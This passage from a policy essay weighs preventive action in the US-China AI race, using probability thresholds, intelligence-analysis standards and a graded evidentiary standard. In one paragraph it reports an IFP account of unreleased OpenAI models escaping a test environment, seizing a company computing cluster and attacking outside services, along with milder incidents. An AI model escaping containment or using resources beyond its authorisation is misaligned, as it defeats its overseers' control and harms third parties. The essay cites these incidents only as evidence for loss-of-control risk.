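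Banta (2018) criticises this kind of proposal but counts it among the most sophisticated defences of preventive war. The proposal's obvious weakness is that nobody could impose its sanctions on the United States or China. Judging the claims would also be hard. Inspectors who searched Iraq could establish that it had no stockpiles, but inspectors searching the broken chips in a bombed data centre would learn little about what its owners had intended.

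American intelligence agencies have a more modest rule about wording. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence usually called Directive 203, gives each expression of probability a range. "Likely" means 55 to 80 per cent, and "unlikely" 20 to 45 per cent. Analysts must not put a probability and a confidence level in the same sentence. A National Intelligence University study mentions that senior readers had been confused by seeing the two together. Under the rule, an analyst might write: "China is unlikely to release the world's most capable model in 2027. We have moderate confidence in this judgment, because we can test its released models but not its unreleased ones."

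The directive also requires analysts to state the assumptions their argument depends on, consider other explanations, name the signs that would change their minds, and tell readers about serious disagreements between agencies. ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards* dates the first version to 2007, five years after the Iraq estimate fell short of several of these standards. The directive binds analysts but not the politicians who quote them, as the claims about Iran in early 2026 showed.

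### Five likely claims

Someone who is 80 per cent sure of each of the five claims behind the AI race, assuming the earlier ones are true, should be only about 33 per cent sure that all five are true. Their confidence should be 64 per cent for the first two claims together, 51 per cent for the first three and 41 per cent for the first four.

In the directive's vocabulary, 80 per cent is the top of "likely" and 33 per cent is "unlikely". If each of the five claims had a 55 per cent chance, the bottom of "likely", their joint chance would be only 5 per cent. An official who calls every claim likely should therefore call the whole argument unlikely at best. Someone who is 90 per cent sure of each claim gets 59 per cent for the whole argument, so the result depends heavily on small differences in confidence that few people could defend.

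A 33 per cent chance of something terrible is still a good reason to take some actions. Working out which ones requires putting each claim in the right place in the threshold formula, p > C/(eL). The first four claims, that China is close behind, is trying to get there first, and would gain an advantage both decisive and lasting, describe the danger, so they belong in p, which is 0.41. The fifth, that the proposed action would secure the advantage for the United States, belongs in e, the share of the danger that acting removes. Counting it in both p and e would make the case for acting look weaker than it is.

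### Two actions compared

All the numbers in this example are assumptions, chosen to show what the answer depends on. Suppose a lasting Chinese decisive advantage would be a loss of 100 to the United States. Suppose losing control of AI would be a loss of 200, because it would harm every country and might be impossible to reverse.

The first action is to improve security and monitoring by protecting American models from theft, watching them for dangerous behaviour, and tracking China's chips.

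- It costs 1 but brings benefits of 0.6 whatever China does, since it also keeps out criminals.
- It removes 5 per cent of the danger from China, or 4 per cent if China responds by hiding more.
- It lowers the chance of losing control by a tenth of a percentage point, which is worth 0.2.

The second action is cutting safety work, so that researchers and chips can go into making models more capable.

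- It costs 5 in lost research.
- It removes 80 per cent of the danger from China, the figure its supporters would give if they were 80 per cent sure of the fifth claim. If China responds with a sprint of its own, this falls to 40 per cent.
- It raises the chance of losing control by ten percentage points, which adds 20 to the cost.

| Effects included | Threshold for security and monitoring | Threshold for cutting safety work |
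|---|---|---|
| Direct costs and benefits only | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| China's response as well | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Risk of losing control, but not China's response | 0.04 | 0.31 |
| Both | 0.05 | 0.63 |

With p at 0.41, security and monitoring are worthwhile in every row. Cutting safety work has a lower threshold than security and monitoring when only direct effects count, and it still passes if either China's response or the risk of losing control is added. With both added, the cost is 25 and acting could save at most 40, so the threshold rises to 25/40, or 0.63, and the policy fails. A government that commissioned separate careful studies of China's reaction and AI safety could therefore approve the policy after each one, because neither study would count both effects.

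The result depends on the assumptions. If losing control were only as bad as Chinese dominance, the threshold would be 0.38 and cutting safety work would narrowly pass. If losing control were twice as bad, cutting safety work would fail if it raised the chance of losing control by more than about six percentage points. Nobody can measure that chance so precisely, but there is evidence that the risk is real. IFP, a think tank in Washington, describes how unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment in July 2026, took over a company computing cluster and attacked outside services. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have reported milder incidents. Anyone who argues for cutting safety work without estimating this risk is in effect assuming it is zero.

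Someone who rates each of the first four claims as 55 per cent likely has a p of 0.09. With everything counted, security and monitoring would still be worthwhile for this person, but cutting safety work would not.

Sabotage scores poorly even without a risk of losing control. If it removed a tenth of the danger, its benefit would be 4.1 when p is 0.41. A 5 per cent chance of starting a war as bad as Chinese dominance would cancel that benefit.

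### Why high stakes support opposite policies

The Bush administration said in its 2002 security strategy, which Shue quotes, that "the greater the threat, the greater is the risk of inaction". People now make much the same argument about AI, but they disagree about which action it calls for. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of commissioned papers, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the long, uncertain period before AGI, when governments are most likely to misjudge each other, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage argues that speed itself is the danger, because companies and countries in a hurry neglect safety and security.

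High stakes cannot settle this, because both policies risk a catastrophe. If both losses in the example were ten times as large, the harm from cutting safety work would rise from 25 to 205, and the most harm it could prevent would rise from 40 to 400. The threshold would fall from 0.63 to 0.51, which is still above 0.41, and it would never drop below 0.5 however large the stakes became. People will want to race if they think only about losing to China, or to stop if they think only about losing control, so a government choosing between the two policies needs to know how much each would change each risk.

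Caution can also increase the overall risk. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues in which spending on safety can have this effect because it encourages competitors to deploy immature systems sooner. Stafford and colleagues also found that closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, and the United States and China are now fairly closely matched in released AI models.

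### A graded standard

The standard in this table is an inference from the historical cases and the existing tests, and no government has adopted it. Each row adds to the requirements of the rows above it.

| Kind of action | Examples | What a government should have before acting |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap, reversible and useful even if the forecast is wrong | Model security, testing, monitoring | A plausible danger and a date for review |
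| Costly but mostly reversible | Chip controls, waiting periods for new models | A dated forecast with a probability, an independent estimate, published dissent and an expiry date |
| Hard to reverse | Cutting safety work, a declared national sprint | Estimates of the rival's response and the added risk of losing control, and a list of observations that would end the policy |
| Violent, or likely to lead to violence | Sabotage, bombing | Evidence of hostile intent and active preparation, good reason to think nothing milder would work, and a case that outsiders can judge |

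Harder-to-reverse actions need better evidence because a government that takes them cannot use what it learns later. In the first worked example of waiting for better intelligence, the expected loss was 45 from acting at once and 37.5 from waiting a year. If the government could undo the action after a year of good news and recover 15 of the 20 it had spent, the expected loss from acting at once would fall to 40. Acting at once would then be almost as good as waiting, and it would protect the government if the window really was closing.

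A forecast should have a date and a result that anyone can check. McKenna's forecast of 17 German dreadnoughts by April 1912 was wrong, but it was specific enough for people to see that, unlike Huang's remark that China "is going to win". IFP expects that by the end of 2026 Chinese organisations will be able to widely deploy a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. This is a good forecast that lacks only a probability.

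The independent estimate should come from people who gain nothing from the answer, like Wiesner's panel on cybernetics. IFP gives an example from AI. Anthropic's own tests suggest that its Mythos models have put AI on a steeper path of improvement, but in August 2026 the independent group Epoch AI had found no recent speed-up. Both may be honest, but a government that had heard only one of them would not know that the evidence was disputed. Publishing dissent serves the same purpose. In 2002 the American public would have learned that the experts disagreed about the aluminium tubes if they had been given a few plain sentences on who had doubts and why.

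Deciding in advance which observations would end a policy can keep it from outlasting its reasons, as the Manhattan Project outlasted the German threat. Supporters of a national sprint could agree, for example, to end it if by December 2027 China had neither started building a data centre on the scale of the largest American ones nor begun buying every advanced chip it could get. IFP also suggests setting a danger threshold for automated AI research in advance. If the research crossed that threshold, companies would have incentives to move people and chips from that research into safety work and practical uses of AI.

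An expiry date is a safeguard in case the list of observations missed something. Kennedy's missile buildup continued after the gap had disappeared because nobody had to justify it again. If a chip control or a waiting period lapsed after a year unless Congress renewed it, its supporters would at least have to produce a new forecast.

### What outsiders can observe

A list of observations is useful only if someone can make them.

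| Indicator | What outsiders can see | What they mostly cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Buildings, cooling and power supply, from satellite and infrared images | What the chips are computing |
| Chips | Factories, official sales and customs records | Smuggled chips and those rented through intermediaries |
| Models | How released models perform on tests | Better models that a company keeps for its own use |
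| Automation of AI research | Whatever companies choose to publish | How much of the work AI does, and how much faster it makes progress |
| Aims | Laws, budgets, purchases and speeches | Secret orders, and what leaders would do with a lead |

Outsiders can see the inputs to AI quite well and released products very well, but the AI race claim is mostly about the development that happens between the two. Satellites can't photograph that work the way Corona satellites photographed launch sites.

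IFP describes better tools that could be built. Meters would identify the type of work a data centre is doing from its power use, spot checks would rerun a small sample of its computations, and AI inspectors would answer one agreed question and then have their memories wiped. None of these is ready, and by an optimistic count barely 50 people in the world work on them. Disclosure rules are also limited. According to IFP, neither California's nor New York's AI law would have required OpenAI to report the July incident.

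Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that intelligence about a rival's AI could ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. He expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and unevenly, so a government could not determine from any single observation that it had arrived. If he is right, nobody can currently meet the requirements in the last row of the standard. He may be wrong about the pace, but outsiders would find it even harder to detect a sudden jump inside a closed laboratory in time.

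### Objections

Oakley's argument suggests the most serious objection, that proof may come too late. A rival's lead in AI might become decisive within months, before any committee had reviewed a forecast. The standard partly allows for this, since it requires very little evidence for modest steps that gain time, and a government can decide in advance what would trigger a drastic step. Someone who claims that the time to act is running out can also give a date. Rubio's date for Iran left at least a year, long enough for more talks. But if AI progress became so fast that no warning could arrive in time, a government that followed the standard could lose. It has to weigh that risk against the risk of attacking a nuclear power by mistake. The legal scholar Matthew Waxman, whom Deeks quotes, observes that waiting until an attack is near makes mistakes less likely, because by then the adversary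 has probably revealed its intentions.

Governments will also say that publishing their evidence would expose their sources. This is sometimes true, but they can usually still publish the forecast, its probability and the dissent. After Israel bombed al-Kibar, the CIA released a 12-minute video and gave a long briefing on the reactor. Other governments hardly criticised the raid, although they had condemned the one on Osirak. Deeks doubts that the evidence fully explains the difference, but thinks wider disclosure of intelligence may do more to settle such disputes than further argument about the law. Hatz cites Zaidi and Dafoe's finding that secrecy can badly damage a government's own deliberations, and Ord's finding that Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security. Secrecy may therefore keep evidence from the people who could correct a forecast without keeping it from the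 rival.

A third objection is that doing nothing also needs justifying. This is correct, and the formula treats action and inaction alike. In the worked example, doing nothing has an expected loss of 41. People who oppose chip controls or a slowdown should have to give dated forecasts of their own, as Buchanan and Keohane would hold states responsible for wrongly blocking an attack. Baldwin's reported refusal to accept even a one per cent risk of war in 1936 would have failed such a test. But force causes harms that inaction does not. Walzer points out that a preventive attacker kills soldiers who were doing nothing wrong, and Shue argues that each such attack gives other states more reason to strike first. Both harms belong in C, so a government should need a much higher probability to bomb a data centre than to leave it alone.
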